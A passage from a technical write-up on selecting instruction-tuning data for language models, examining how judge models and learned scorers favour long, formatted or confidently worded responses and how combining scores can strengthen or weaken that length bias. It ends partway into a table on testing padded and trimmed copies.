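Mirza and colleagues selected 100,000 examples from a pool of 707,000 and trained five base models, with 1.7 to 10 billion parameters, from the Falcon, Llama, Mistral, Qwen and SmolLM families. They compared the models on 13 benchmarks. On average, the full pipeline beat random selection, choosing the longest responses, Deita, and choosing examples by the product of the pipeline's own scores without quotas or clusters. It also beat training on the whole pool on average, although the whole pool was better for two of the five models. With Mistral-7B, 50,000 selected examples were enough to beat the whole pool.

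Unlike Deita's tests, this experiment compares the product alone with the product plus a method for keeping the set varied. The second did better, but the pipeline adds quotas and clusters together, so the result doesn't show which of them helped. Mirza and colleagues also used training questions from five of the benchmarks, including GSM8K and MATH, for the difficulty scorer. The test questions were different, but the scorer may have learned to favour examples that resemble them.

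The results were less clear when a judge model graded the answers. For Mistral-7B, the full pipeline was best on length-controlled AlpacaEval but only matched random selection on MT-Bench. Mirza and colleagues suggest this may be because all the selected sets contained GPT-4 responses, which can strongly affect MT-Bench scores.

*LASER* also reports a test on an unbalanced pool. Mirza and colleagues picked two of the seven types at random and kept all of their examples, plus a 4% remainder from the other five. From this pool of 366,000, they selected 25,000 examples with each method and trained Mistral-7B on each selection. Selecting by quality or difficulty alone mostly preserved the imbalance, Deita made it worse, and the full pipeline largely removed it. Still, no method had a clear advantage, and random selection came out slightly ahead, but not significantly.

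One possible reason is that the rare types had too few good examples. The five types had only about 14,000 examples in total, so a balanced set of 25,000 would have to include a large share of them, even weak ones. Mirza and colleagues caution that they tested only one kind of imbalance. Still, a balanced set isn't necessarily better, and a developer should check how many good examples each type has before setting its quota.

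### What a diversity filter doesn't catch

All of these methods measure similarity mainly by meaning. A thousand long answers, each with an introduction, a bulleted list and a cheerful closing line, can pass a similarity limit if they cover different subjects, such as tax law, sourdough and sorting algorithms. The kept set then has only one style. Embeddings may pick up some of that style, but the difference in subject can easily outweigh it.

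Clustering doesn't solve this either, because the scores still determine which example is kept from each cluster. Suppose each cluster has seven examples, roughly the average when selecting 100,000 from 707,000, and one answer in five contains a list. If lists are spread randomly across clusters and answers with lists always score higher, the kept answer has a list whenever at least one of the seven does. The probability of that is $1 - 0.8^7$, or 79%, so answers with lists go from 20% of the pool to 79% of the kept set, even though every cluster is represented. Quotas by task have the same limitation, since they fix how many coding or writing examples to keep but not what the answers look like.

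A developer has to measure style separately to control it. In the early rounds of training Llama 3, Meta noticed too many emojis and exclamation marks in its data and wrote rules to remove or change the affected examples. It also searched for overused phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I apologize", then limited the share of examples that contained them.

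## How length and style preferences get into the scores

A preference for long or polished text can enter the scores before any formula combines them. The judge model may already favor such text, or a scorer may learn to favor it from training examples in which the better versions are also longer. A complexity scorer may also give a long instruction a high score even when it isn't demanding.

### Why a correlation with length isn't enough

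Suppose a developer finds that longer answers in a pool get higher scores. A simple model shows what this could mean. Let $m$ be an answer's merit, $\ell$ its length in hundreds of words and $\varepsilon$ random noise, and suppose the judge's score is

$$s = m + \beta \ell + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\beta$ is the length bias, the number of points the judge adds for each 100 words that do nothing to improve the answer. If the developer fits a straight line through the scores and lengths in the pool, and the noise is unrelated to length, the expected slope is

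$$\beta + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(m, \ell)}{\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}.$$

The second term describes how merit changes with length in that pool. If merit rises by 0.3 points on average for each extra 100 words, an unbiased judge produces a slope of 0.3, and a judge with a bias of 0.1 produces a slope of 0.4. The developer can't tell from the slope alone which judge is biased. The second term can also be negative, for example if long answers contain more mistakes, and can then hide a real bias.

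A paired test avoids this problem. The experimenter makes two versions of the same answer that differ in length but not in merit, and the judge scores both. Subtracting one score from the other gives

$$s_2 - s_1 = \beta(\ell_2 - \ell_1) + (\varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_1).$$

When a judge scores two versions of the same response, one edited to be longer, the response's merit cancels out in the difference between the scores, and the noise averages out over many pairs. The same method can measure the effect of lists, tone or citations. This only works if the edit leaves the merit unchanged. If the added words explain something useful, the longer version deserves a higher score. Careful experimenters therefore have people compare the versions, or include a control in which the merit does change.

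Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, show how ambiguous a correlation can be. They collected two sets of answer pairs about scientific questions, on which experts had already voted, and had four open models judge the same pairs. They then used a regression to estimate how the chance of choosing an answer changed with its length relative to the other answer. The regression also accounted for citations and for content that appeared in only one of the answers. The table gives the change in percentage points when the difference in length grows by one standard deviation:

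| Who chose | 12,249 pairs | 169 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | −1.2 (not significant) | +21.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +10.1 | +9.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +11.1 | +11.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | +9.4 | +5.9 |

On the larger set, the three models seem biased because they favoured longer answers and the experts did not. On the smaller set, they favoured longer answers less than the experts did. The models behaved similarly on both sets, but the experts' choices differed greatly, perhaps because the sets came from different annotators and compared different answers. The fourth model, Skywork-Critic, showed no significant preference for length on either set. Hou and colleagues describe their results as correlations because a regression can only adjust for the properties it includes.

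### Tests that change only the length

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) ran paired tests on five judges between April and June 2025. For 50 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short answer and then an expanded version that was supposed to elaborate without adding facts. The short answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. Each judge saw both answers and could choose either or call a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one, so 0 means no preference and +1 means it always chose the longer answer.

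As a control, Soumik took 25 thorough answers and cut each to about 40% of its length, stopping at the end of a sentence. The longer answer in each pair is more complete, so a good judge should choose it. Another test compared the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold text. The judges saw those pairs in both orders.

| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Chose the complete answer over the cut one | Preference for markdown |
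|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% | +0.68 |

The control is most informative for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. They had little or no preference for the longer answer in the first test but nearly always chose the complete answer in the second, so they responded to missing content rather than to length. The control is less informative for Llama and the Gemini models, because a judge that simply prefers long text would also pass it.

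The negative score for Claude Sonnet 4 suggests that some judges mark padding down, but the evidence is weak. A score of −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs out of 50, which may be chance. Also, 16 of the 50 "expansions" were shorter than the original answers. Soumik corrected for this by counting whichever answer was longer, but in those 16 pairs the longer answer is the original, not the padded one.

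The preference for length also depended on the prompt. Soumik tested a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria, including completeness and depth of reasoning, and presented the answers in both orders. GPT-4o's bias score rose from −0.04 to +0.28 and Claude Sonnet 4's from −0.12 to +0.14, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from +0.40 to +0.32. Asking for reasoning without the criteria raised GPT-4o's score almost as much, to +0.26, so the criteria can't fully explain that increase. A developer who tests a judge for length bias should therefore use the exact prompt that will score the pool.

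Soumik's judges compared two answers, but data selection usually relies on scores for one example at a time. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of scoring in *Inside the Unfair Judge*. They collected answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks and had a language model make small edits to each answer. One edit added a few explanatory or transitional phrases, and another made the answer terser. The judge then scored each version separately from 1 to 10.

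With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, the original answers averaged 5.84, the padded versions 6.00 and the trimmed versions 5.24. The 0.76-point gap between the padded and trimmed versions is about half the scores' standard deviation of roughly 1.5. Trimming lowered the average by 0.60 points, almost four times the 0.16 points that padding added. If its scores are used as a gate, such a judge may do more harm by rejecting good terse answers than by admitting padded ones.

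The effect varied by subject. On GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, padding raised scores by an average of 0.32 points and trimming lowered them by 0.82. On GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems, padding raised scores by 0.04 and trimming lowered them by 0.39. Each average has a standard error of about 0.07, so padding may have had no effect on GSM8K scores.

Six graduate students compared 250 of the length edits with the originals, three students per pair, to check whether the edits had changed the answers' quality. On a scale where 3 means equal quality, the edited versions averaged 2.94. Xu and colleagues also tested six other judges, but they mainly report averages over many kinds of edit, including notes about what earlier reviewers thought. On those averages, GPT-4.1's scores changed much less than Llama-3.1-8B's. Edits meant to look unfavourable lowered GPT-4.1's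 scores by 0.36 points and Llama's by 0.85.

### Formatting, tone and citations

In Soumik's tests, most judges had a stronger preference for markdown than for length, and the markdown preference varied by topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time on mathematics and reasoning questions (+1.00), but scored +0.25 and 0.00 on creative writing. GPT-4o preferred plain prose for creative writing (−0.45). If a judge with such preferences selected the training data, it would favour headings and lists more in the mathematics examples than in the stories.

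Headings and lists can make a technical answer easier to read, so some preference for them might be justified. To check this, two people, one of them Soumik, chose between the versions in 30 of the pairs. They picked markdown in 57% of their choices, while four of the five judges picked it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs and the fifth, GPT-4o, picked it in 53%. The two readers agreed only 53% of the time, so neither format was clearly better for them. This supports calling the four judges' strong preference a bias, although two readers are too few to establish how large it is.

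A stricter test sets style against quality by giving the worse answer the attractive feature. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark JudgeBiasBench this way in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*. They started with pairs in which people had chosen the better answer. For each feature, they used Gemini 2.0 Flash to remove or weaken it in the better answer and add it to the worse one, changing as little else as possible. They kept only the edited pairs on which Gemini 2.5 Pro still agreed with the human choice.

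The benchmark also separates bias from plain error. A judge that doesn't know the square root of 36 may prefer a wrong answer for reasons unrelated to style. The benchmark therefore counts only the pairs that a judge got right before the edits, and reports the percentage that it got wrong afterwards. Confident wording and specific figures or technical terms are two of the other features it tests:

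| Judge | Length | Formatting | Confident tone | Citations | Specific details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 22.1 | 5.9 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0 | 12.2 | 9.0 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 17.6 | 11.6 | 10.6 | 10.0 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 13.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2 | 22.4 | 17.7 | 12.9 | 12.5 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.0 | 41.1 | 35.3 | 28.2 | 45.5 |
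| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 12.5 | 22.2 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 7.8 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo, which also did the judging for AlpaGasus and Deita, changed two thirds of its correct choices when the worse answer became the longer one. Auto-J-13B, a model trained specifically to judge, changed even more of them, 73.8%. Length edits changed the choices of the Skywork reward model in the last row about as rarely as those of the best general-purpose judges, but formatting changed more than a fifth of its correct choices.

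High accuracy on unedited pairs doesn't guarantee this resistance. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, another reward model, was right on 83.1% of them, almost the same as the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2. But the edits changed 23.3% of its correct choices, compared with 11.4% for the Skywork model.

Some of the changed choices are probably noise, because a judge can choose inconsistently between two similar answers. Over all twelve features, Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched from the correct answer to the wrong one 384 times and from wrong to correct 291 times, so much of its reported sensitivity may be inconsistency. GPT-3.5-Turbo switched from correct to wrong 1,087 times and from wrong to correct only 118 times, which is much stronger evidence of bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which favours longer answers in Soumik's test, filtered the length pairs and kept 291 of 500. It may have removed some of the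 pairs in which length is most persuasive, which would make the other judges look less biased than they are.

Tone and citations had smaller effects when Xu and colleagues tested single scores. Adding a few scholarly words raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score from 5.84 to 6.01, though the graduate students rated the tone edits as equal in quality to the originals. Adding plausible academic references barely changed the average, at 5.86, but marking claims with "[citation needed]" and adding a note that no source supported them lowered it to 5.05.

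Hou and colleagues also tested the effect of citations by damaging the reference lists in the smaller of their two sets. They left the text alone and changed the publication years or shuffled the words in the titles. All four judges became less likely to choose the damaged answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points. A wrong reference makes an answer worse, so this drop isn't a bias in itself. But wrong past years lowered the preference more than future years did, although a future year is obviously impossible. The judges couldn't look up the sources, so their choices may have depended little on whether a citation was valid.

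### How a scorer learns to favour length

A scorer can develop a length bias even if the judge that trained it has none. Deita's prompts for rewriting and scoring responses both call for depth and detail, which are easiest to add by writing more.

In Liu and colleagues' book example, the first response already answers the question but scores only 2, and the other versions get longer as their scores rise to 5. Here the prompt itself rewards length, so ChatGPT may be following the criteria, and a less biased judge could give the same scores.

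In other examples the extra detail is useful and the longer version deserves its higher score, but a scorer trained on them can still learn a bias towards length. Suppose that in nearly every set of rewrites, the response with more substance also has more words. Word count would then predict the judge's ratings almost as well as substance does, and training would do little to make the scorer rely on substance instead. The scorer may then overrate long, padded responses from other sources.

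Training a scorer on long but poor responses would correct its preference for length, because these examples pair a high word count with a low score. Deita's data contain some by accident, when a rewrite fails and the judge gives it a lower score. A developer training a new scorer could add them on purpose by padding some responses without improving them and giving the padded versions the same score as the originals.

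The choice of judge may add to the problem. On JudgeBiasBench, adding specific figures and technical terms to the worse answer changed 45.5% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's correct choices. Deita's judge ranks six versions, while JudgeBiasBench's compares two answers, so the result may not carry over directly. Still, it is risky to use such a judge to train a scorer whose criteria include detail, because the judge can reward detail even in a worse answer.

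### Length in the complexity score

Deita's complexity scorer reads only the instruction, so a long instruction can affect the score directly but a padded response can't. The word allowance for ChatGPT's rewrites lets the fifth version be up to 100 words longer than the original. In the training data, an instruction's length therefore tends to indicate how many times it has been rewritten, and so its likely score.

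*LASER* plots Deita's complexity score against input length and finds that longer inputs score higher. Apart from the effect of adding up scores across turns, some of this rise may reflect real difficulty, because a request with six conditions is longer than a request with one and often harder to satisfy. The plot shows only a correlation, so it can't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of length itself. A paired test could do so by comparing an instruction's scores before and after adding polite phrases or background that don't make the task harder.

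Length alone is a poor substitute for the complexity scorer. Liu and colleagues selected the 6,000 examples with the longest instructions from their weak pool, and the resulting model scored 4.00 on MT-Bench. The complexity scorer's selection gave 5.57, and even random selection gave 4.93. One likely problem is that an instruction can be long without being demanding, as when someone pastes an article and asks for its title. The complexity score may partly reflect length, but it must also reflect something more useful.

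### Selecting by response length

The result was very different for responses. On the same pool, selecting the 6,000 longest responses gave a score of 5.65, practically equal to the 5.67 from Deita's quality scorer. The scorer may mostly measure length, or the two selections may differ but produce equally good models, for example if the longest responses in a weak pool are also the most careful ones. A developer can check how many examples the two selections share, and whether the scorer still distinguishes good responses from bad ones of about the same length.

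A model trained on long responses tends to write long answers, and MT-Bench doesn't correct for length, so part of either selection's score could reflect the grader's preference for long answers. The comparison therefore can't show that length makes training data better, or that the quality scorer adds nothing.

*Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) provides evidence that judges do not simply reward length. In the paper, GPT-3.5-Turbo rated the accuracy of the 1,000 longest responses in Alpaca and gave most of them only 3.5 out of 5, too low to pass the AlpaGasus threshold of 4.5. Yet the same model was one of the most susceptible to length bias on JudgeBiasBench.

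These two results don't necessarily conflict. With the AlpaGasus prompt, the judge rates only accuracy, and a long response has more room for mistakes. In terms of the earlier formula, merit may fall with length at the top end of Alpaca, which would outweigh any points the judge adds for length itself. Limiting the prompt to accuracy may also make the judge less sensitive to length. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would have to run the accuracy prompt on padded and unpadded versions of the same responses.

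## When combining scores strengthens a bias, and when it weakens it

If a judge's scores favour long text, adding a second score can make the examples in the kept set even longer or bring their lengths closer to those in the pool. The effect depends mainly on whether the second score also favours long text. The calculations below use invented pass rates and correlations, so they illustrate the effect rather than measure it. Published lengths of kept sets only partly agree with them.

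### Adding a second gate

Suppose half of the examples in a pool are long and half are short, and the two groups are equally good. Long examples pass each gate with probability 0.4 and short ones with probability 0.2. Among examples of the same length, passing one gate doesn't affect the chance of passing another.

With one gate, 40 of every 100 long examples and 20 of every 100 short ones pass, so 67% of the kept set is long. If examples must pass two gates, 16 long and 4 short ones remain, and 80% of the kept set is long. With three gates, the share is 89%. Each gate doubles the ratio of long to short examples because long ones are twice as likely to pass. An OR rule with two gates keeps 64 long examples and 36 short ones, so 64% of its kept set is long.

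These figures exaggerate the effect of adding gates. Each extra gate also makes the kept set smaller, and a developer who got the same size by raising the threshold of a single gate would tilt the set too. To separate the two effects, suppose that the scores of long and short examples follow normal distributions with the same spread. The pass rates of 0.4 and 0.2 then mean that long examples score 0.59 standard deviations higher on average. The last column of the table shows the result of using one gate and moving its threshold until it keeps the same share of the pool:

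| Rule | Share of pool kept | Long share of kept set | Long share with one gate of equal strictness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gate | 30% | 67% | 67% |
| Two gates, AND | 10% | 80% | 74% |
| Three gates, AND | 3.6% | 89% | 79% |
| Two gates, OR | 50% | 64% | 62% |

Adding a second gate raises the share of long examples by 13 percentage points. About seven of those points come from keeping fewer examples, and the other six come from the second gate itself.

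The OR rule seems milder than a single gate only because it keeps more of the pool. If the developer sets the thresholds so that each rule keeps 30% of the pool, long examples make up 67% of the selected data with one gate, 70% with OR and 71% with AND. An OR rule like the one Meta used for Llama 3 therefore doesn't protect against a bias that both scores share.

A second gate without the bias helps. If it passes 30% of both long and short examples, the two gates together keep 9% of the pool, and the share of long examples stays at 67%. Keeping 9% with the biased gate alone would raise that share to 75%.

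### Adding or multiplying two scores

Since ranking by a product is the same as ranking by the sum of the logarithms, one calculation covers both rules. Take the logarithms of the two scores and standardise them, so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let $a$ and $b$ be their correlations with length, and $r$ their correlation with each other. The covariance of their sum with standardised length is $a + b$, and the variance of the sum is $2(1 + r)$. The correlation of the combined score with length is therefore

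$$\rho = \frac{a + b}{\sqrt{2(1 + r)}}.$$

Suppose both scores have a correlation of 0.3 with length. If length is the only thing they have in common, their correlation with each other is $0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$, and the combined score has a correlation of 0.41 with length, higher than either score's alone. If only one score correlates with length and the two scores are uncorrelated with each other, the combined score's correlation with length is 0.21, lower than the biased score's.

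The second score doesn't have to be perfectly neutral to weaken the bias. The combined correlation is lower than $a$ whenever

$$b < a\left(\sqrt{2(1 + r)} - 1\right).$$

With $a = 0.3$ and $r = 0$, this means any $b$ below about 0.12.

Standardising gives the two scores equal influence, which a product of raw scores doesn't guarantee. If the logarithms of quality and complexity have standard deviations $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_c$, and $a$ belongs to quality and $b$ to complexity, the formula becomes

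$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_q a + \sigma_c b}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_c^2 + 2r\sigma_q\sigma_c}}.$$

Multiplying a biased score by a neutral one weakens the bias only if the neutral score varies enough to change the ranking. Suppose the logarithms of complexity and quality are uncorrelated, and that of complexity has three times the standard deviation. If complexity has a correlation of 0.3 with length and quality has none, the product's correlation with length is 0.28, so it is almost as biased as complexity alone. If quality is the biased score instead, the product's correlation is only 0.09.

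### Shared errors and separate errors

The same formula applies to anything the scores measure, including merit. Suppose merit and length are uncorrelated, each score correlates at 0.5 with merit, and the first score correlates at 0.3 with length. The table shows the effect of adding different second scores. Except in the third row, the two scores are correlated only through merit and length.

| Second score | Correlation between the scores | Combined score and merit | Combined score and length |
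|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Same length bias | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Same length bias and many other shared errors | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| No length bias | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| Opposite length bias | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0 |

When both scores have the same bias toward longer answers, combining them raises the correlations with merit and length in the same proportion. Random errors that differ between the scores partly cancel out, so the combined ranking depends more on whatever the scores share, whether that is a preference for good answers or for long ones.

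A second score from the same judge therefore adds less information than it seems to, because both scores partly reflect the answer's length. If the scores also share most of their other errors, as in the third row, adding the second one barely improves the ranking. Using a second judge without the length bias, rather than one with the same bias, slightly raises the combined score's correlation with merit and roughly halves its correlation with length.

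The effect grows with the number of scores. Suppose one judge rates an answer on ten criteria, each related to merit and length as in the second row. The average of the ten ratings correlates at 0.78 with merit, but its correlation with length rises to 0.47. Splitting one rating into many narrow ones can make the ranking more precise without making it less biased.

### How strict selection enlarges the tilt

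A weak correlation can have a large effect when the budget is a small part of the pool. If scores follow a normal distribution, the top 2% average 2.42 standard deviations above the mean. This is the strictness of Deita's selection of 6,000 examples from 300,000, before its diversity filter. If average length also rises in a straight line with the score, the average length of the kept set shifts by

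$$2.42 \times \rho$$

standard deviations of length. That is 0.73 for one score with a correlation of 0.30, 0.98 for two scores that share the bias, and 0.51 when the second score is neutral.

Text lengths are usually skewed, with a few very long examples, so it makes sense to apply the model to the logarithm of length. Assume a standard deviation of 0.8 in natural logarithms, which means that about two thirds of the texts are between 0.45 and 2.2 times the typical length. The table gives the typical length (the geometric mean) of the kept set divided by that of the pool:

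| Share of pool kept | One biased score | Two scores with the same bias | One biased and one neutral score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.21 | 1.30 | 1.14 |
| 10% | 1.52 | 1.77 | 1.35 |
| 2% | 1.79 | 2.20 | 1.51 |

If a typical response in the pool has 200 words, a typical selected response at the strictest budget has about 360 words with one biased score and about 440 with two. Adding a second biased score at a 10% budget increases length by almost the same amount as keeping one biased score and cutting the budget to 2%.

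*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) reports how such a tilt grows with strictness, though for different data. It selects preference pairs, in which one of two responses is marked as the better one. The selection methods estimate how much each pair affects the trained model, so no judge is involved. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the preferred response is the shorter one, compared with 40.3% in the whole pool:

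| Selection method | 10% of pairs kept | 90% of pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 80.6 | 41.7 |
| Influence functions | 57.2 | 41.3 |
| TRAK | 45.3 | 40.1 |

Random selection of 10% gave 39.9%, so the tilt came from the selection methods. The normal model reproduces TracIn's 80.6% if its scores have a correlation of a little under 0.6 with a preference for the shorter response. With that correlation, the model predicts about 44% when 90% of the pairs are kept. The measured figure was 41.7%, so the model gets the pattern right but overestimates the tilt when most pairs are kept. According to the paper, the count identifies a shift in the selected data but doesn't show that the shift made the trained models worse.

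### When the two scores read different texts

Deita's complexity scorer isn't given the response, so Deita's two scores can share a bias toward long responses only if some feature of the instruction predicts the length of the response. The instruction's length is the obvious candidate.

Suppose the complexity score has a correlation of 0.5 with instruction length, and instruction length has a correlation of 0.3 with response length. If nothing else connects the complexity score to response length, their correlation is $0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.15$. Combining the complexity score with a quality score that has a correlation of 0.30 with response length gives a score with a correlation of 0.31, so adding the complexity score barely changes the bias.

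In some pools, long instructions tend to have short responses because they often contain a passage to classify or summarise. If the correlation between instruction length and response length is −0.2 instead of 0.3, the combined score's correlation with response length falls to 0.14. But a short request for a proof or a business plan is demanding and needs a long answer, so complexity scores can favour long responses even when the instructions are short. Summing the scores over the turns of a conversation adds a separate bias towards length, regardless of which text each scorer reads.

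Selection can also shift the lengths of instructions and responses in opposite directions. In *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence*, the subset with the highest instruction-following difficulty had very short instructions but the longest responses of any method compared, averaging 317 tokens. A developer who measured only each example's combined length could miss part of such a shift.

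### Measured lengths of kept sets

Published measurements show that filters can favour either shorter or longer documents. In a comparison of filters for pretraining text, *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) reports that randomly chosen documents averaged about 3,500 characters, while those selected by the DCLM filter averaged 2,500 and those selected by FineWeb-Edu averaged 5,100. These biases are almost equal and opposite as ratios, because DCLM's average is shorter than the random average by a factor of about 1.40 and FineWeb-Edu's is longer by a factor of about 1.46. Under the model, if the two filters' scores had equal spread and each filter selected the same share of documents, the sum of the scores would hardly favour either length.

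Average response length also varied widely among the 10,000-example subsets in *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence*, from 317 tokens for instruction-following difficulty down to 115 for SelectIT. According to Mirza and colleagues, SelectIT also combines several assessments, using token probabilities, different wordings of the prompt and more than one model. Combining assessments from language models therefore doesn't always select long responses.

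Selecting by a score can favor shorter solutions even when the score tends to rise with length. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* examines methods that select worked solutions to which a model assigns a high average log probability. Longer solutions tended to have higher log probabilities, yet the selected solutions averaged about 9,800 tokens and the rejected ones about 15,400. The paper attributes this to the length of the individual reasoning steps, which affected selection more than the length of the whole solution. A model that relies only on a score's overall correlation with length would therefore predict the wrong result here.

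The closest published comparison to the product formula comes from Jia, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting LLM via Learning from Data Iteratively and Selectively*. They selected 5% of Alpaca with several methods and compared the number of words in the responses. Three of the methods use instruction-following difficulty:

- Superfiltering ranks by difficulty alone.
- GraphFilter multiplies difficulty by a score for distinctive phrases in the instruction.
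- IterIT, the paper's own method, multiplies difficulty by a similar score for the response.

GraphFilter's responses were shorter than Superfiltering's, and IterIT's were longer. This fits the model, in which a second score based on the instruction can dilute a preference for long responses, while one based on the response can strengthen it. The evidence is only suggestive, because the methods differ in other ways. IterIT, for example, recalculates the difficulty scores before each pass through the training data.

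IterIT tilted strongly toward long responses. Jia and colleagues compared its subsets with the 5% of examples that had the longest responses, and found that about half of the examples in the two sets combined were in both. For sets of equal size, this means that about two thirds of IterIT's examples were among the longest 5%. In the normal model, a score with a correlation of 0.41 with length would select only about a fifth of its examples from the longest 5%.

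The longest responses in Alpaca probably had some real value for training, because they improved results on benchmarks that don't favor long answers in the way a judge might. Llama-3-8B trained on the 5% of Alpaca with the longest responses averaged 57.84 on seven benchmarks, including mathematics, knowledge and code. It averaged 47.41 when trained on the full pool and 53.49 when trained on Deita's selection.

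The subset Deita selected from Alpaca had shorter responses than the full pool, the opposite of what would happen if its two scores both favored long responses. Alpaca has no multi-turn conversations, so summing scores over turns had no effect. Unless the diversity filter caused the difference, at least one of the two scores must have correlated negatively with response length in this pool.

*H-MSAE* suggests that it may be the quality score. In selecting data from Tulu 3, a pool of about 939,000 conversations, the paper reports that Deita's quality scorer prefers shorter examples, and gives this as the reason for controlling the length of the examples it keeps. One might expect the scorer to prefer longer examples, because the better responses in its training data also tend to be longer. Its preference may differ between pools, for instance if the long examples in one pool contain more mistakes.

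The same paper reports that the 50,000 examples selected by Deita had an average quality score of 3.776, slightly below the 3.848 of a random subset. This is odd for a method that multiplies by that very score. If the logarithms of the two scores have equal spread, the correlation between quality and the product is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + r}{2}},$$

which is never negative, so the product should select examples with at least average quality. With unequal spreads it can be negative, but only if $r < -\sigma_q/\sigma_c$. In other words, complexity must vary more than quality, and the two must tend to move in opposite directions.

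Mirza and colleagues found that Deita's complexity score tends to rise with input length. If the quality scorer preferred short examples, the two length biases would partly cancel when the scores were multiplied, but complexity would dominate the ranking and the selected examples would be of lower quality. Summing scores over turns could also lower the average quality, and the diversity filter may have skipped some of the best examples. To tell these causes apart, a developer could rank only the single-turn examples in the pool by the product of the two scores, without the filter, and check whether the average quality of those selected is still below that of a random subset.

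## Checking the kept set and correcting the scores

Deita selected shorter-than-average responses from Alpaca, although its quality scorer's training data might suggest it would select longer ones. A developer therefore can't predict a skew from the scoring method alone and has to measure it in each kept set, preferably before training. The checks below start with the one that takes the least work.

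### Comparing the pool with the kept set

The table compares an invented pool of 100,000 examples with a kept set of 5,000. Every row is an example of a bad result.

| Property | Pool | Kept set | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median instruction length, in words | 40 | 95 | The complexity score treats long instructions as demanding |
| Median response length, in words | 180 | 390 | The quality score rewards length |
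| Average number of turns | 1.4 | 3.1 | The formula adds up scores over turns |
| Responses with a list or heading | 22% | 61% | The judge favours formatting |
| Coding examples | 12% | 5% | The threshold is too strict for code |
| Responses written by the judge's own model family | 30% | 55% | The judge favours its own family's style |

Chance can't explain gaps this large, because in about 95% of random subsets of 5,000, between 21% and 23% of the responses would contain a list or heading.

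A change in the mix of subjects can also change the average response length. Suppose half of a pool is mathematics, with responses averaging 300 words, and half is factual questions, with responses averaging 50. The pool average is 175 words. A kept set with 80% mathematics averages 250 words, even if the selection ignores length within each subject. The developer should therefore also compare lengths within each task type and each source.

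In *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems*, Pang, Wei and colleagues (2024) used their method, DS2, to select 10,000 examples from a pool of 300,000 that combined five collections. One of these, WizardLM, made up a third of the pool but 60% to 70% of the kept set. Its responses are on average nearly twice as long as those in the collection with the next-longest responses, and more than four times as long as those in the other three. Pang and colleagues attribute its large share to its higher quality, which is plausible, but the judge may also have favoured its long responses. Comparing the lengths of the selected and rejected WizardLM examples would show whether the selection also favoured longer responses within that collection.

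The check should also cover whether judges' scores depend on which model wrote each response. *Play Favorites* (2025) compared judges' scores with human ratings to estimate how much each judge favours its own model family. GPT models and Claude Sonnet 3.5 strongly favoured their own families, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own. The analysis included a separate length term for each judge, because a judge might otherwise seem to favour its own family when that family just writes longer answers.

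### Relating the scores to length

Next, the developer can calculate how strongly each score and the combined score correlate with length. Instruction length and response length need separate calculations, preferably within each task type. If the combined score correlates more strongly with length than either score does alone, combining the scores has increased the length bias.

A correlation between length and score can miss a curved relationship, so it helps to also list the average length at each score. *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026) did both for the judge that scored its models' answers. The correlations were at most 0.15. Answers with the top score of 7 were shorter on average than those with a 6. GPT-5's answers were two to four times as long as those of the paper's own models but didn't score higher.

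This result is reassuring for comparing models, but a correlation of 0.15 could still matter in data selection. Under the normal model used earlier for strict selection, keeping the top 2% of a pool by such a score would make the typical response about a third longer.

If people have already marked which of two answers is better, the developer can measure the bias in a way that takes merit into account. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), which studies judges of answers about images, defines length bias as

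$$\text{LB} = \text{accuracy when the longer answer is better} - \text{accuracy when the shorter answer is better}.$$

A judge that is right in 90% of the pairs where the longer answer is better, and in 60% of the pairs where the shorter answer is better, has a bias of 30 percentage points toward longer answers. If a judge scores answers one at a time, the answer with the higher score is counted as its choice. This difference overstates the bias if the pairs where the shorter answer is better are also harder to judge.

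### Testing padded and trimmed copies

Paired tests can separate bias from merit without human preferences. The developer takes about 200 responses from the pool, makes a padded copy of each that adds words but no content, and makes a trimmed copy that leaves out something useful. The judge scores all three versions with the same prompt that it uses for the pool. Soumik explains how to interpret the two kinds of copy together, and his reasoning carries over to single scores:

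| Padded copy scores | Trimmed copy scores | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
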